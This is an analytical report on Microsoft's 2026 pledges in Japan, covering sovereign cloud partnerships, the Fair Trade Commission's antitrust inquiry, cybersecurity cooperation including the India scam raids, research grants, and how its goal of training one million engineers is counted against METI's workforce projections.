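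These projects are part of a broader programme of state-led investment. Takaichi's government named AI and semiconductors among 17 strategic fields in November 2025, and an investment plan followed in June 2026. Microsoft's investment fits the programme's aim of having more computing in Japan but does little to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, which is also an aim.

The government has never treated American ownership as a reason to exclude a cloud company. The Government Cloud is meant for some of the country's most sensitive records, including residents' registrations, taxes and insurance, and more than 1,700 local governments have to move their main systems to a common standard. On 27 March 2026 the Digital Agency announced that it had approved services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Sakura for the new fiscal year. Sakura was the only Japanese company among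 them. On the same day the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on cybersecurity, invited bids to set up and run its own cloud on Microsoft's Azure until June 2027.

Japanese officials evidently consider Azure safe enough for much public work. They may have accepted the legal risk because the foreign services were more capable, or because for years no Japanese service met the requirements. Sakura won provisional approval in November 2023 and full approval more than two years later.

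### More choice or more dependence

Supporters of the deal can point to that delay, since building a cloud with as many functions as Azure takes years and a Japanese company that wants to use AI in 2027 cannot wait. If the company could keep its Azure tools and move only the sensitive calculations to Sakura, it would have an option that neither Microsoft nor Sakura offers alone. Takuya Hirai, a member of parliament who chairs a party committee on digital policy, made a version of this argument in Microsoft's announcement, praising the investment for supporting growth "in collaboration with Japanese partners".

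Acompany goes further and argues that sovereignty is "control of trust", not ownership, and that Japan can therefore rent foreign computing as long as it can verify that nobody else reads the data. The argument is reasonable where secrecy is the main concern, though Acompany has a commercial interest in it because it sells the means of verification. Verification also doesn't help a customer whose supplier cuts off service.

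Sakura, one of the two partners, makes much of the opposing case. Its April results presentation listed a growing "IT trade deficit" and exposure to exchange rates among the problems facing Japan's public sector. It offered its own cloud as a way to keep IT spending in Japan and avoid prices that move with the dollar. Critics could add that a customer's engineers would grow more used to Microsoft's tools, making Azure harder to leave.

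Japan's digital deficit is the amount by which its payments abroad for services such as cloud computing, software and online advertising exceed what it earns from selling them abroad. By the usual measure, it was about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Renting all of Sakura's GPUs for a year would cost about 19 billion yen, or 0.3 per cent of that. The partner service could therefore help individual customers without noticeably reducing the deficit.

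Microsoft's own data centres could widen or narrow Japan's digital deficit. When Microsoft serves a Japanese customer from Osaka instead of Singapore, more of the customer's payment goes to Japanese electricity, builders and staff. But new capacity also lets Microsoft sell more, and part of the revenue from each sale goes to Microsoft companies abroad for software and services. The servers are mostly imported, but they count as goods, so they don't appear in the digital deficit. Much of the money Sakura spends on its purchases, including some of METI's subsidy, also goes abroad, to Nvidia.

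The service has not opened yet, which weakens the case that the partnership gives customers more choice. Once it opens, the best test will be whether customers can leave Azure and keep working on the same Sakura machines without first rebuilding their systems. If they can, the partnership will have added a real option, and otherwise the critics will have been mostly right.

### The competition inquiry

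The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, is investigating whether Microsoft makes it hard to use other clouds. It inspected Microsoft Japan's offices in February 2026, about five weeks before Smith met Takaichi. According to Jiji Press' *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction*, the company is suspected of telling business customers that they would have problems on clouds other than Azure, making Microsoft 365 unavailable on those clouds, and charging more to customers who used rivals such as Google and Amazon. Arab News' *Microsoft Japan probed over alleged anti-trust violation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Microsoft was "fully cooperating".

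The commission made the inquiry official on 4 March. It named Microsoft, Microsoft Japan and Microsoft Ireland Operations, and listed five products, Windows Server, the Windows desktop system, SQL Server, Microsoft 365 and Visual Studio, according to GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices*. It suspects that Microsoft's licence terms restrict the use of these products on competing clouds or make them more expensive to use there. It also asked other companies for evidence, according to MLex's *Japan watchdog calls for input on Microsoft cloud, software practices* (2026).

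The commission said in March that it had not yet determined whether Microsoft had broken the law. The inquiry was still open at the end of May, when Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan Microsoft probe follows cloud concerns identified in 2022 JFTC report*, described it as a shift from studying the cloud market to enforcing the law in it. The earlier study, which Japan summarised in a note to the OECD, came out in June 2022 and drew on interviews with cloud companies and others in the market. No decision on Microsoft was public by early December 2026. That isn't unusual, since the commission took about 18 months over a case against Google that ended in an order in April 2025. At the same pace, it would decide on Microsoft around September 2027.

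Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is further ahead. In an earlier inquiry, it found that Microsoft's licensing "is harming competition in cloud services", according to its *Invitation to comment* on a new investigation into Microsoft's business software. One remedy it has considered would require Microsoft to price its software fairly and without discrimination, whichever cloud the software runs on. In October 2026 the CMA was concerned that Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). A British finding doesn't bind Japan, and the Japanese commission has to examine Microsoft's conduct in its own market.

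Licensing affects sovereignty because many Japanese companies run their accounts and databases on Windows Server and SQL Server. If these cost more on another cloud, a company may stay on Azure even when it would prefer a Japanese operator. Sakura may be less affected than Amazon or Google, because some of Microsoft's strictest terms since 2019 have applied only to the largest cloud companies. Even so, the partnership would not resolve the commission's concern, because customers who reach Sakura's GPUs through Azure are still Azure customers.

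### What a customer should look for in the contract

A company with sensitive data should ask both Microsoft and the Japanese partner for terms like these, rather than rely on the word "sovereignty" in a press release.

| Subject | A term worth relying on | A term that sounds similar but promises less |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Storage, processing, backups, logs and support files all stay in Japan | "Customer data" stays in Japan, with no definition |
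| Access | A list of the companies and countries whose staff can log in, with a record the customer can inspect | Access only "as needed" to provide the service |
| Keys | The customer holds the keys, and Microsoft cannot use them without its approval | The provider encrypts all data |
| Verification | The customer can check attestation reports itself before sending data | The provider certifies that its systems are secure |
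| Government demands | The provider sends investigators to the customer, gives notice where the law allows and goes to court when it has grounds | The provider complies with applicable law |
| Suspension | The customer can reach the partner's GPUs directly if Azure stops working | A refund for the hours lost |
| Change of ownership | The customer can leave without a penalty if a foreign company takes over the operator | Notice after the sale |
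| Exit | Fixed prices and deadlines for moving data out, and software licences that cost the same elsewhere | The customer can download its data |

The change-of-ownership term is useful even for a company as firmly Japanese as Sakura, because ownership can change during a contract of several years. The trading house Sojitz recently sold part of its stake in Sakura.

A contract can require a provider to tell a customer about a demand for its data, but an American judge can forbid the provider to do so, sometimes for a year or more, and no contract can override that. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, investigators who want to read the files will have to ask the customer, which will then know about the demand.

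## Cybersecurity cooperation and research grants

In the "trust" part of its April announcement, Microsoft promised to share intelligence on cyber threats with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, work more closely with the National Police Agency, and support researchers with grants and fellowships. Of these, the police work has the strongest record, because an operation in 2025 led to arrests in India.

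### What Microsoft and the Japanese government would exchange

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that helps others spot or stop them. The simplest kind is a technical trace, such as the internet address of a server used in an attack or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Threat intelligence can also describe how a group usually breaks in or which software weakness it has started to use.

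Japanese government bodies already share cybersecurity information with each other. In a published agreement of December 2024, the defence ministry, METI and the Information-technology Promotion Agency committed to sharing attack methods, software vulnerabilities and advice on preventing repeat attacks. Each decides for itself what it can share.

Microsoft and the National Cybersecurity Office would each contribute information the other lacks. Microsoft runs email, sign-in systems and security software for customers around the world, so it can see when one attacker tries many companies. The Office hears from Japanese victims and foreign governments. If a power company in Osaka reported that an unknown server had been sending commands to its network, for example, the Office could pass the server's address to Microsoft, which could search its own records for other organisations the server had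 contacted. Microsoft could then warn them, block the address in its security products and tell the Office how the attacker's software works. They would have to act quickly, because an attacker can move to a new server within hours.

The promise is vague. Microsoft wrote that it would "continue to strengthen" its collaboration with the Office, but it did not describe the existing cooperation or set a target. In the same passage, it offered to support "the adoption of AI and secure cloud solutions", which it sells, so part of the promise is hard to distinguish from marketing. The warnings may still be valuable.

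### The new office and the 2025 law

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office opened on 1 July 2025 (*Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office*, Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025). It replaced and expanded a centre founded in 2015 (*Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, Communications of the ACM). Much of its work is routine. On 9 October 2026, for example, it sent ministries instructions on passwords, software updates and suppliers' security to pass on to local bodies and companies (*Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*, Hürriyet Daily News).

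The Office also coordinates Japan's policy of active cyber defence, which lets the government act against an attacker's servers before they cause serious harm. Parliament approved the policy in two linked laws in May 2025, and it comes into force in stages.

| Part of the policy | Start | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | 1 April 2026 | An independent body reviews the government's use of its new powers |
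| Reporting by companies | 1 October 2026 | Operators of essential services register important systems and report attacks on them |
| Neutralising servers | 1 October 2026 | Police and the armed forces may break into attacking servers and disable them |
| Communications data | By 23 November 2027 | The government may collect international internet traffic and analyse technical details such as addresses, but not the content of messages |

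The reporting duty applies to companies designated under Japan's economic security law. There were 257 of them in July 2025, including 64 in finance and 48 in electricity, according to the Office's guide, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) says they have six months to register systems they already had. A company that ignores an order to report an attack faces a fine of up to 2 million yen (about $12,500), a small amount for a large bank.

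To neutralise a server, officers log in remotely, often through a weakness like the one the attacker used. They look for the attack programs, then delete them or change the settings to lock the attacker out. The committee must approve this in advance unless there is no time to ask. Officers must also consult the foreign minister if the server may be abroad, which will usually be the case because 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. Breaking into a computer in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. The government argues that international law excuses this when it is the only way to stop a grave and imminent danger, but the other country might disagree.

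The policy affects Microsoft regardless of its April pledge. Software and cloud companies count as suppliers, according to a guide by the Miyake law firm. The government can tell suppliers about a weakness in their products and, if essential services use those products, ask the suppliers to deal with it. Police can also order the administrator of a server used in an attack to act, which could involve Microsoft if a criminal had rented the server on Azure.

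Suppliers can also join a council in which the government shares confidential warnings. Members who leak them face up to two years in prison. Joining would be a concrete way for Microsoft to carry out its promise of "mutual threat intelligence sharing", but it has not announced that it has joined. The government now has reasons apart from the April pledge to contact Microsoft about weaknesses and attacks, so more contact would be poor evidence that the pledge had changed anything.

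### How investigators shut down criminal servers

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers, investigators and analysts, leads its work with the police. An operation against an online scam usually goes roughly like this:

1. Victims, or groups that help them, report the web addresses and phone numbers in fake warnings.
2. Analysts look for other addresses with the same phone number, page code or registration details, so one report can lead to hundreds of pages.
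3. Microsoft closes any servers on its own cloud and asks other hosting companies to close theirs. It can also ask a court for control of the web addresses.
4. Microsoft adds the addresses to the block lists in its browser and security software, which protects users even while a server is still running.
5. Police follow payments, phone records and seized devices to the people behind the scam.

A company can do most of the first four steps, but only the police can search a building or arrest anyone. Closing servers without arrests tends to work only briefly, because web addresses are cheap. In May 2025 Microsoft blocked, suspended or deleted about 2,300 addresses used by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, according to The Brussels Times' *Cybersecurity*. Lumma's operators were active again within weeks.

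### The 2025 raids in India

In its April announcement, Microsoft cited one earlier success with the Japanese police, involving a technical support scam. In such scams, a fake virus warning fills the victim's screen and gives a phone number. The person who answers claims to work for Microsoft or another well-known company, persuades the victim to install remote-control software, and charges for a useless repair or gets into the victim's bank account.

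The case began when the Japan Cybercrime Control Center (JC3), a non-profit organisation, sent Microsoft identifying details of fake warnings aimed at Japanese users. Microsoft's analysts combined these with the company's own data, and its Digital Crimes Unit traced a wider network that included the makers of the warnings and the people handling payments. The unit then alerted Japan's National Police Agency and India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), according to Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025).

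On 28 May 2025 the CBI raided 19 places in Delhi, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh. The operation led to six arrests and closed two call centres. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that Japan's police also announced the arrests. The Tribune's *CBI nabs key accused in cyber scam targeting Japan nationals* reports that the CBI credited Microsoft with "critical technical inputs", so Microsoft is not the only source for the claim that it made a real contribution.

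Microsoft counted about 200 victims, roughly 90 per cent of them over 50. Indian officials put the losses at more than 20.3 million yen, or about $140,000 at the time, according to PTI's *Tech support scam CBI busts illegal call centres cheating Japanese citizens* (2025). The true losses may have been much larger. One call centre received about 147 million rupees, or $1.7 million, from a company that prosecutors suspect of passing on victims' money, according to the Delhi High Court's bail ruling in *Komal Kumar versus Central Bureau of Investigation* (2026). The defence says the payments were ordinary business.

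According to the ruling, the fake warnings sat on web addresses that "largely used Microsoft Azure servers", a detail missing from Microsoft's account. Microsoft was therefore helping to combat a fraud that used both its name and its cloud. This gives it an interest of its own in such cases, though its help is no less useful, and hosting the servers may have made them easier to close.

Microsoft said it had also taken down about 66,000 malicious domains and web addresses worldwide since May 2024, using JC3's information and other data. That total is a weak measure of success because one gang can create thousands of addresses automatically. The arrests are better evidence, although three of the first six people arrested were callers. The CBI later caught an alleged co-owner of one call centre in July and the alleged organiser of another by early November. In February 2026 the other alleged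 co-owner was still at large, and the trial had not begun because the court had not framed charges.

The operation is a reasonable model for the expanded partnership, but it was small compared with the problem. Trend Micro's help desk in Japan received 2,035 enquiries about such scams in the first half of 2023 alone. The operation was the Digital Crimes Unit's first partnership with a Japanese organisation to help victims, so a second and third case would be a clear sign of progress.

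### What $1 million buys for researchers

The $1 million grant programme is for researchers in Japan who want to use AI for large-scale analysis and simulation. Microsoft argued that many of them lack the computing they need. It did not say how many grants it would award, how large they would be, or whether researchers would receive money or Azure credit. Credit would cost Microsoft less than its face value because Azure's prices include a profit margin. Researchers also could not spend it with Sakura or another supplier.

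Microsoft gave even less detail about the fellowships, which are meant to give future research leaders practical AI skills and contacts with scientists abroad. It did not announce the number of places, any payment or a start date, and the description could fit anything from a two-week course to a salaried two-year post.

Microsoft presented the grants alongside the Japanese government's commitment to invest 60 trillion yen in science and technology over five years. The grants total about 160 million yen, or about 1/375,000 of that sum. No company could be expected to match a national science budget, so a fairer comparison is with the $10 million Microsoft promised in 2024 for two university research partnerships, which is ten times the value of the new grants.

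The programme looks more useful when measured in computing time. At the roughly $2.50 per GPU-hour that Sakura earns on average, $1 million buys 400,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run about 46 GPUs continuously for a year, or to train the 70-billion-parameter language model described earlier, which needs about 260,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200. But the newest GPUs cost more than Sakura's average, and large clouds often charge several times as much for short rentals. At $7 an hour, the programme would buy only about 143,000 GPU-hours, too few to finish training that model.

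Microsoft will more likely divide the money. Ten grants of $100,000 would each pay for an eight-GPU server for about seven months at the lower price, or two and a half months at the higher one. That could make a difference to a university group simulating new battery materials. But Microsoft wrote that its research programmes would help national investment lead to "research breakthroughs rather than computing constraints", and 46 GPUs are too few to do that for a whole country.

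### What outsiders can check

| Promise | What could become public | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | A signed agreement, council membership, joint warnings | The information exchanged, how quickly it arrived and whether it stopped an attack |
| Work with the police | Raids, arrests, court records, web addresses taken down | Current investigations and leads that came to nothing |
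| Research grants | Winners, amounts, published papers | What the computing cost Microsoft |
| Fellowships | Names, numbers, length and payment | Whether the fellows would have done the same work anyway |

Some secrecy about threat intelligence is justified, because an attacker who learns that investigators have found a server will abandon it, but the existence of an agreement need not be secret. Microsoft signed a memorandum on cybersecurity with the Czech agency NÚKIB (2025), which named the signatories. It signed another with Australia on 9 June 2026, according to GovTech Review's *Microsoft signs MOU with government on cybersecurity and infrastructure* (2026). In May, NATO announced a partnership with the company that covers threat intelligence, according to The Next Web's *NATO just formalised cybersecurity partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, and ESET* (2026). No similar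 document with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office had become public by early December 2026. A memorandum would set out what each side had agreed to do, though it would not show that they were sharing useful information.

Cyberattacks have given Japan many occasions to use Microsoft's help. In July the government adopted a policy on detecting threats early, after an attack on the frozen-food maker Nichirei disrupted related businesses (Jiji Press, *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*, 2026). A wave of data breaches then hit dozens of companies and government agencies. On 6 November Prime Minister Takaichi's government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million), which includes a METI team of experts who will use AI against hackers and cooperate with technology companies from friendly countries (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity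 package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). The ABC News report does not name Microsoft, though it would be an obvious partner.

Microsoft's news from Japan adds little. Its June 2026 newsletter for Japanese public bodies featured the company's first security round table for operators of critical infrastructure, but that meeting took place on 11 March, three weeks before the pledge. No new joint operation with the Japanese police had become public by early December. The India case took about a year from the first takedowns to the raids, so an investigation that began in April 2026 could easily still be under way.

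The oversight committee must report to parliament how many requests to neutralise servers it receives and approves, and must publish a summary. These figures will show how often Japan uses its new powers, but the law does not require the committee to name the company that supplied the information behind a request.

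## Counting one million trained engineers

Microsoft promised to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030 but has not defined "train". The word could mean anything from watching a video to passing an exam, and Microsoft has reported both kinds of figures in other countries.

### Who counts towards the million

Microsoft will run the programme with Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank. The online and hands-on courses cover five Microsoft products: Azure, GitHub, Microsoft Foundry (for building AI applications), GitHub Copilot (an assistant that writes code) and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft did not say how long the courses last, whether they end in a test or how many people each partner will send. It also did not limit the programme to the partners' own staff.

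The April announcement words the goal in two ways, which lead to very different totals. If only engineers and developers count toward the one million, the 580,000 union members would bring the total to 1.58 million. If "workers" also count, Microsoft could include the union members and would need only 420,000 engineers. The narrower, more detailed wording is the better guide, but Microsoft could quote either one in 2030.

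Jiji Press reported that Microsoft aims "to foster one million AI developers and engineers", but Microsoft did not promise that Japan would gain a million new specialists. A bank's software developer who took a two-hour course on GitHub Copilot would fit the April wording without changing jobs.

### The 3.4 million people already counted

In April 2024 Microsoft set a goal of training more than three million people in Japan in AI within three years. It said the training was aimed at full-time and part-time workers, developers, students and especially women. Two years later it announced that it had "helped more than 3.4 million people in Japan develop AI skills", a number equal to one in twenty of the country's workers.

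Microsoft is not known to have published a definition of a trained person for this count, and nobody outside the company is known to have checked the count. The best clue to what it means is Microsoft's account of the union courses, which differs between languages. Microsoft says in English that it "helped skill" 3.4 million people, but in Japanese that it gave 3.4 million people the opportunity to learn about AI, which could include people who never finished a course or never started one.

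The programmes Microsoft listed for reaching the goal included workshops for developers, seminars for small companies, a course for managers and a course with the United Nations University that teaches the basics of AI in under ten hours. A count of attendees would be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of what they could do afterwards.

According to the union account, Microsoft reached three million people in 16 months, or by around August 2025 if it started counting at the pledge. That is about 190,000 people a month. If the total then rose to 3.4 million by April 2026, the rate fell to about 50,000 a month. Either training slowed by almost three quarters after Microsoft met its goal, or the 3.4 million figure was already out of date in April.

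Microsoft has been more open about how it counts trainees in Nigeria. It reported training four million people there, but according to TechCabal's *Microsoft trained 4 million Nigerians in tech skills in 3 years*, the company describes that figure as "reach", meaning people who had accessed its learning resources. About 350,000 of them actively took part, and 70,000 earned certificates. Nonye Ujam, Microsoft's director of government affairs for West Africa, said, "Certification is the proof." Odeyinka's *Microsoft Says It Has Trained Over 4 Million Nigerians in 5 Years*, which appears to cover the same briefing, gives lower figures of 63,000 people completing a course of study and 43,000 earning certificates.

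On those numbers, between 1 and 2 per cent of the people Microsoft reached in Nigeria earned a certificate. The same share of one million would be 11,000 to 17,500 people. The Japanese share should be higher, since working engineers supported by their employers are more likely to finish a course than members of the public, but the example shows how much an accurate count of people reached can differ from an accurate count of people certified.

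| What Microsoft counts | Example | What it tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Opening access" to training for 200,000 more people in New Zealand | Courses are available |
| Audience | An online assembly in Britain, "watched by more than 30,000 students" | People saw something about AI |
| Enrolment | 500,000 enrolments at one Australian training institute | People signed up, some perhaps more than once |
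| Certificate | A target of 500,000 certified people in Indonesia | People met a set standard |

The New Zealand wording comes from Microsoft. The British example comes from *Skilling up*, an article by Hardman, the head of Microsoft UK. He listed the assembly among the company's efforts to give a million people AI skills but did not say whether its viewers counted toward the million. The Australian enrolments are part of a pledge to train three million people by the end of 2028, which Microsoft (2026) announced three weeks after its Japanese pledge.

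Indonesia is the most useful precedent. Microsoft trained 1.2 million "participants" there in the first year, then set a target of 500,000 certified people for the second, and a company director spoke of "going beyond participation numbers" (Microsoft, 2026). In July 2025 the company also promised to help 20 million people worldwide earn an AI credential within two years, though the easiest of these credentials covers only basic knowledge (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could therefore have used certification, a stricter measure than participation, for its Japan target, but it did not.

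### How large a million is

Training a million people between April 2026 and the end of 2030 means about 210,000 a year. If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the rate is about 267,000 a year.

Microsoft's last count of people trained in Japan grew much faster, by an average of 1.7 million a year. If the company counted engineers as generously as it counted those people, and found them at the same rate, it would reach a million by early November 2026. An announcement that it had met the goal years early would therefore be weak evidence of success.

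Finding that many engineers is harder. The five partners employ very roughly 350,000 to 400,000 people in Japan, including accountants, sales staff and factory workers. Even if all of them took a course, Microsoft would need at least 600,000 people from other companies. The partners' subcontractors and customers are the obvious place to look, because large Japanese technology companies subcontract much of their programming to smaller ones.

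Japan's 2020 census counted about 1.25 million IT engineers. A million different people would be four fifths of that number, so Microsoft would have to train most of the profession or define "engineers and developers" broadly enough to include students, factory engineers and office workers who build simple tools. Unless Microsoft removes duplicates, it could also double-count someone who takes an Azure course in 2027 and a GitHub course in 2029.

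### The projected shortage of AI and robotics workers

Microsoft presented the training as a response to a METI projection that Japan would be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040. METI had already replaced that figure with 3.39 million in its revised projection, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026). It finalised the numbers on 5 March 2026, four weeks before Microsoft's announcement.

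The two totals are close, but METI calculated them from very different numbers. The original numbers in the table come from slides published by the education ministry, MEXT (2025).

| | Original projection, 2025 | Revised projection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1.96 million (2021) | 2.36 million (2022) |
| Workers needed in 2040 | 4.98 million | 7.82 million |
| Workers available in 2040 | 1.72 million | 4.43 million |
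| Shortage | 3.26 million | 3.39 million |

The original projection had the number of these workers falling by 2040, but the revision has it almost doubling. METI added regional trends and looked more closely at how AI and robots would affect each occupation, and its estimates of both demand and supply rose by about 2.7 million or a little more. The projected shortage stayed about the same, but because its two components changed so much, it deserves less confidence than a figure as precise as 3.26 million suggests.

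METI calculates the shortage in three steps:

1. It estimates how many workers each industry will need in 2040, then divides them into occupations using past trends and estimates of how much of each job AI and robots could do.
2. It estimates how many people will be working, from forecasts of population and employment rates, and divides them into occupations using past trends.
3. It subtracts the demand from the supply in each occupation.

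The industry figures come from a model that a government research institute built with METI (Fukao, 2025, *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*). They assume that domestic investment grows by 4 per cent a year to 200 trillion yen in 2040, a target shared by government and business, and that the economy grows by 1.7 per cent a year after inflation. Without an active industrial policy, growth would be only 0.1 per cent, according to METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026). Japan would then presumably need far fewer of these workers. The shortage shows what could hold back an ambitious plan, and METI does not present it as the most likely outcome.

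"AI and robotics workers" is also a loose translation. METI's term means people who put AI, robots and similar technology to use. METI counts them by occupation, and the occupations include mechanical engineers and several kinds of IT engineer. Few of them would be AI specialists in the usual sense. METI also doesn't expect a large shortage of workers overall. It projects a surplus of 4.37 million office workers and a shortage of 2.6 million in manual and service jobs.

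Microsoft's programme is poorly matched to the industries where METI projects shortages of AI and robotics workers. METI projects a surplus of 1.02 million of these workers in information and communications, the main business of most of Microsoft's five partners. It projects shortages in manufacturing (1.25 million), wholesale and retail (770,000) and other industries that use technology more than they sell it. Training engineers at NTT Data or Fujitsu could help, because they build systems for factories and shops. But the 580,000 union members, many of whom work for manufacturers, match the projected shortage better than the million engineers do.

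### Whether short courses could fill the gap

A course adds to METI's supply of workers only if someone who takes it moves into one of these occupations. Teaching Copilot to a software engineer does not add an engineer, though it may make that engineer faster, which could reduce the number Japan needs. If 5 per cent of the million were people changing careers, the programme would supply 50,000 workers, or 1.5 per cent of the shortage.

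Ten hours of study is also too little to train an engineer. A million people taking ten-hour courses would study for 10 million hours in total, about as much as 5,000 people studying full time for a year.

Still, METI's figures leave some room for retraining. In them, 1.35 million of the missing workers are university arts graduates, so METI doesn't expect science graduates to do all of this work. A surplus clerk who already knows how a parts factory does its ordering and scheduling could learn to automate some of it with AI, and a short course might be a sensible first step. The clerk would then need months of practice and an employer willing to change the job.

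AI itself may change the target before 2040. METI expects faster progress in AI to raise demand for these workers and to cut the number of office workers needed from 10.4 million to 6.8 million. A forecaster interviewed by Recruit College Management (2026) instead expects demand for some of these workers to fall. His latest estimate, which accounts for AI agents and robots, is that Japan will have too many workers overall in 2040. He said that AI could replace half of a computer systems analyst's working hours but only 6 per cent of an IT project manager's, and that the need for people who mainly write programs was already disappearing. If he is right, a course in writing code with GitHub Copilot prepares people for the part of the job that is shrinking fastest, and they would benefit more from learning to specify, check and manage the work.

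### Evidence that AI training works

There is no known independent study of Microsoft's Japanese courses, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In one of the most relevant experiments, Microsoft's own researchers studied 388 employees of the American clothing company Gap at a training day (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, and the researchers varied how people learned to use it.

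In one task, pairs of employees wrote a plan together. Half the pairs had to discuss it in a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. These pairs produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked however they liked. The method was hard to follow, and only 37 of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified used Copilot together as intended.

In the other task, employees worked alone. One group had ordinary lessons in Copilot's features, and the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and improving its answers over several rounds. Among the best documents, the second group's were better. However, one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, many people handed in nothing, and the AI model that graded the documents was sensitive to their length. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot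 show whether training is better than having the software alone. The results suggest that the content of a course matters, and that a plausible method can make work worse.

Farach and colleagues argue that the main difficulty for most companies is now how people fit AI into their work, rather than access to it. A promise to give 580,000 people access to courses may not solve that problem.

Larger trials are under way. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes one with more than 700 customer managers at the bank BBVA in Spain and Mexico. Managers at about half of 300 branches get three hours of in-person training, while the others have the same AI tools but no training. The researchers will compare sales, customer satisfaction and time spent on paperwork. The trial runs until June 2027 and probably cannot detect an effect smaller than about a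 quarter of the usual spread between managers. Microsoft and its partners could run a similar test in Japan by training some offices a few months before others.

Evidence on pay is weaker still, and most of it concerns the use of AI, not training. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* describes a study of Danish employment records from 7,000 workplaces, in which the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found modest productivity gains and almost no effect on pay or working hours. Their data came from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much less capable. A more recent review by the International Labour Organization, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), found that productivity gains were real but uneven and often unverified. Workers reported saving a few per cent of their hours.

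### The union's reasons for taking part

The Japanese Electrical Electronic and Information Union, known as Denki Rengo, has more than 180 member unions. It started the courses with a small group to adjust their content, then signed a memorandum with Microsoft to extend them to all its members.

Masashi Jimbo, the union's president, argues that people who learn to use AI do better work, that better work leads to better pay, and that this protects jobs. The Danish results give little support to the claim that better work leads to better pay. But a union is in a better position than most to secure that pay, because it can bargain with employers for a share of any gain.

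Yasuhiro Mizokami, a union official who was among the first to take the course, gives a more modest account. He started by using AI to summarise meeting minutes and now uses it to compare policy documents. He checks the sources himself, having learned early on that AI answers are not always correct, a lesson that would be just as useful with another company's AI.

Japanese workers also have fewer training alternatives than workers elsewhere. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency reports in *AI時代のデジタル人材育成* that 85.1 per cent of Japanese companies lack the staff to lead digital projects, a much higher share than in the United States or Germany. Japan also ranks low among the countries surveyed for on-the-job training and independent study. A free course from a foreign software company may be the only AI training some union members are offered.

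### Training that also sells software

One objection is that Microsoft is teaching people to use what it sells, since all five products in the programme for engineers are its own. An engineer who knows Azure well is likely to recommend it. If one in ten of the million engineers each led an employer to buy one more Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, at the $30 a month that Microsoft has charged large companies, Microsoft would take in $36 million a year.

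Several of the partners were Microsoft customers before the pledge. In a March 2025 announcement about the spread of its own AI, Microsoft named Hitachi, Fujitsu, NTT Data and SoftBank among companies using or developing AI. Some of their engineers would have had to learn Microsoft's products even without the pledge, and Microsoft could still count them toward the million.

An experiment with another company's software shows how training and sales can become hard to separate. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro et al. (2026) set out to test short AI courses and reminder emails on about 10,000 bank employees. Three of the investigators work for OpenAI, and the main measure of success is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools. The researchers also planned to record whether employees used Google's Gemini less. More messages may mean that employees are getting more done, but they also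 benefit OpenAI.

The courses are still useful. Companies that already pay for Azure need people who can run it safely, and an engineer has to practise on some product. Some skills, such as spotting mistakes in code written by AI, are useful anywhere, while others, such as finding Azure's billing settings, are useful only on Azure. Microsoft could answer much of the objection by publishing the course outlines and letting people prove their skills in an exam written by someone else. In Australia it is developing part of its training with a trade union institute, which gives workers some say over the content.

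### Courses for Kyushu's chip industry

Microsoft has a separate programme for Kyushu, the southern island where much of Japan's chip industry is based. It was the first large foreign technology company to join the Kyushu Semiconductor Human Resource Development Consortium, a group of companies, schools and public bodies. Through the consortium, Microsoft will expand CyberSmart AI, a free programme that began in March 2025. Participants learn how attackers use AI and how security teams can use it to find and respond to them.

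The programme could help protect factories but won't do much to staff them. METI estimates a chip factory costing 1.5 trillion yen would need about 10,000 workers once it was running, including those who make its equipment nearby. About 3,700 would be production workers and 2,600 professional and technical staff. A course on cyberattacks would be relevant to only a small share of the 10,000. The consortium called Microsoft's membership "a starting point". The simplest sign of progress would be a list of the companies and colleges taking part.

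### What a progress report should contain

Microsoft is not known to have published a progress report on the million engineers or the union courses by early December 2026. A useful one would fit on a page and would give:

- the number of different people trained, with duplicates removed and union members listed separately;
- how many enrolled, finished and passed a test, and how many hours each course took;
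- how many were already engineers, and how many worked for the five partners;
- test results from before and after the course, including a task where the AI gives a wrong answer;
- how many were doing different work a year later;
- the name of an outside body that had checked a sample of the records.

Testing people before and after training would not be difficult. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment that measures people's starting ability, gives them a short course over about three working days and then tests them again. The skills tested include writing precise instructions for an AI and checking its answers for errors and bias. Microsoft could do the same with a random sample of a few thousand trainees.

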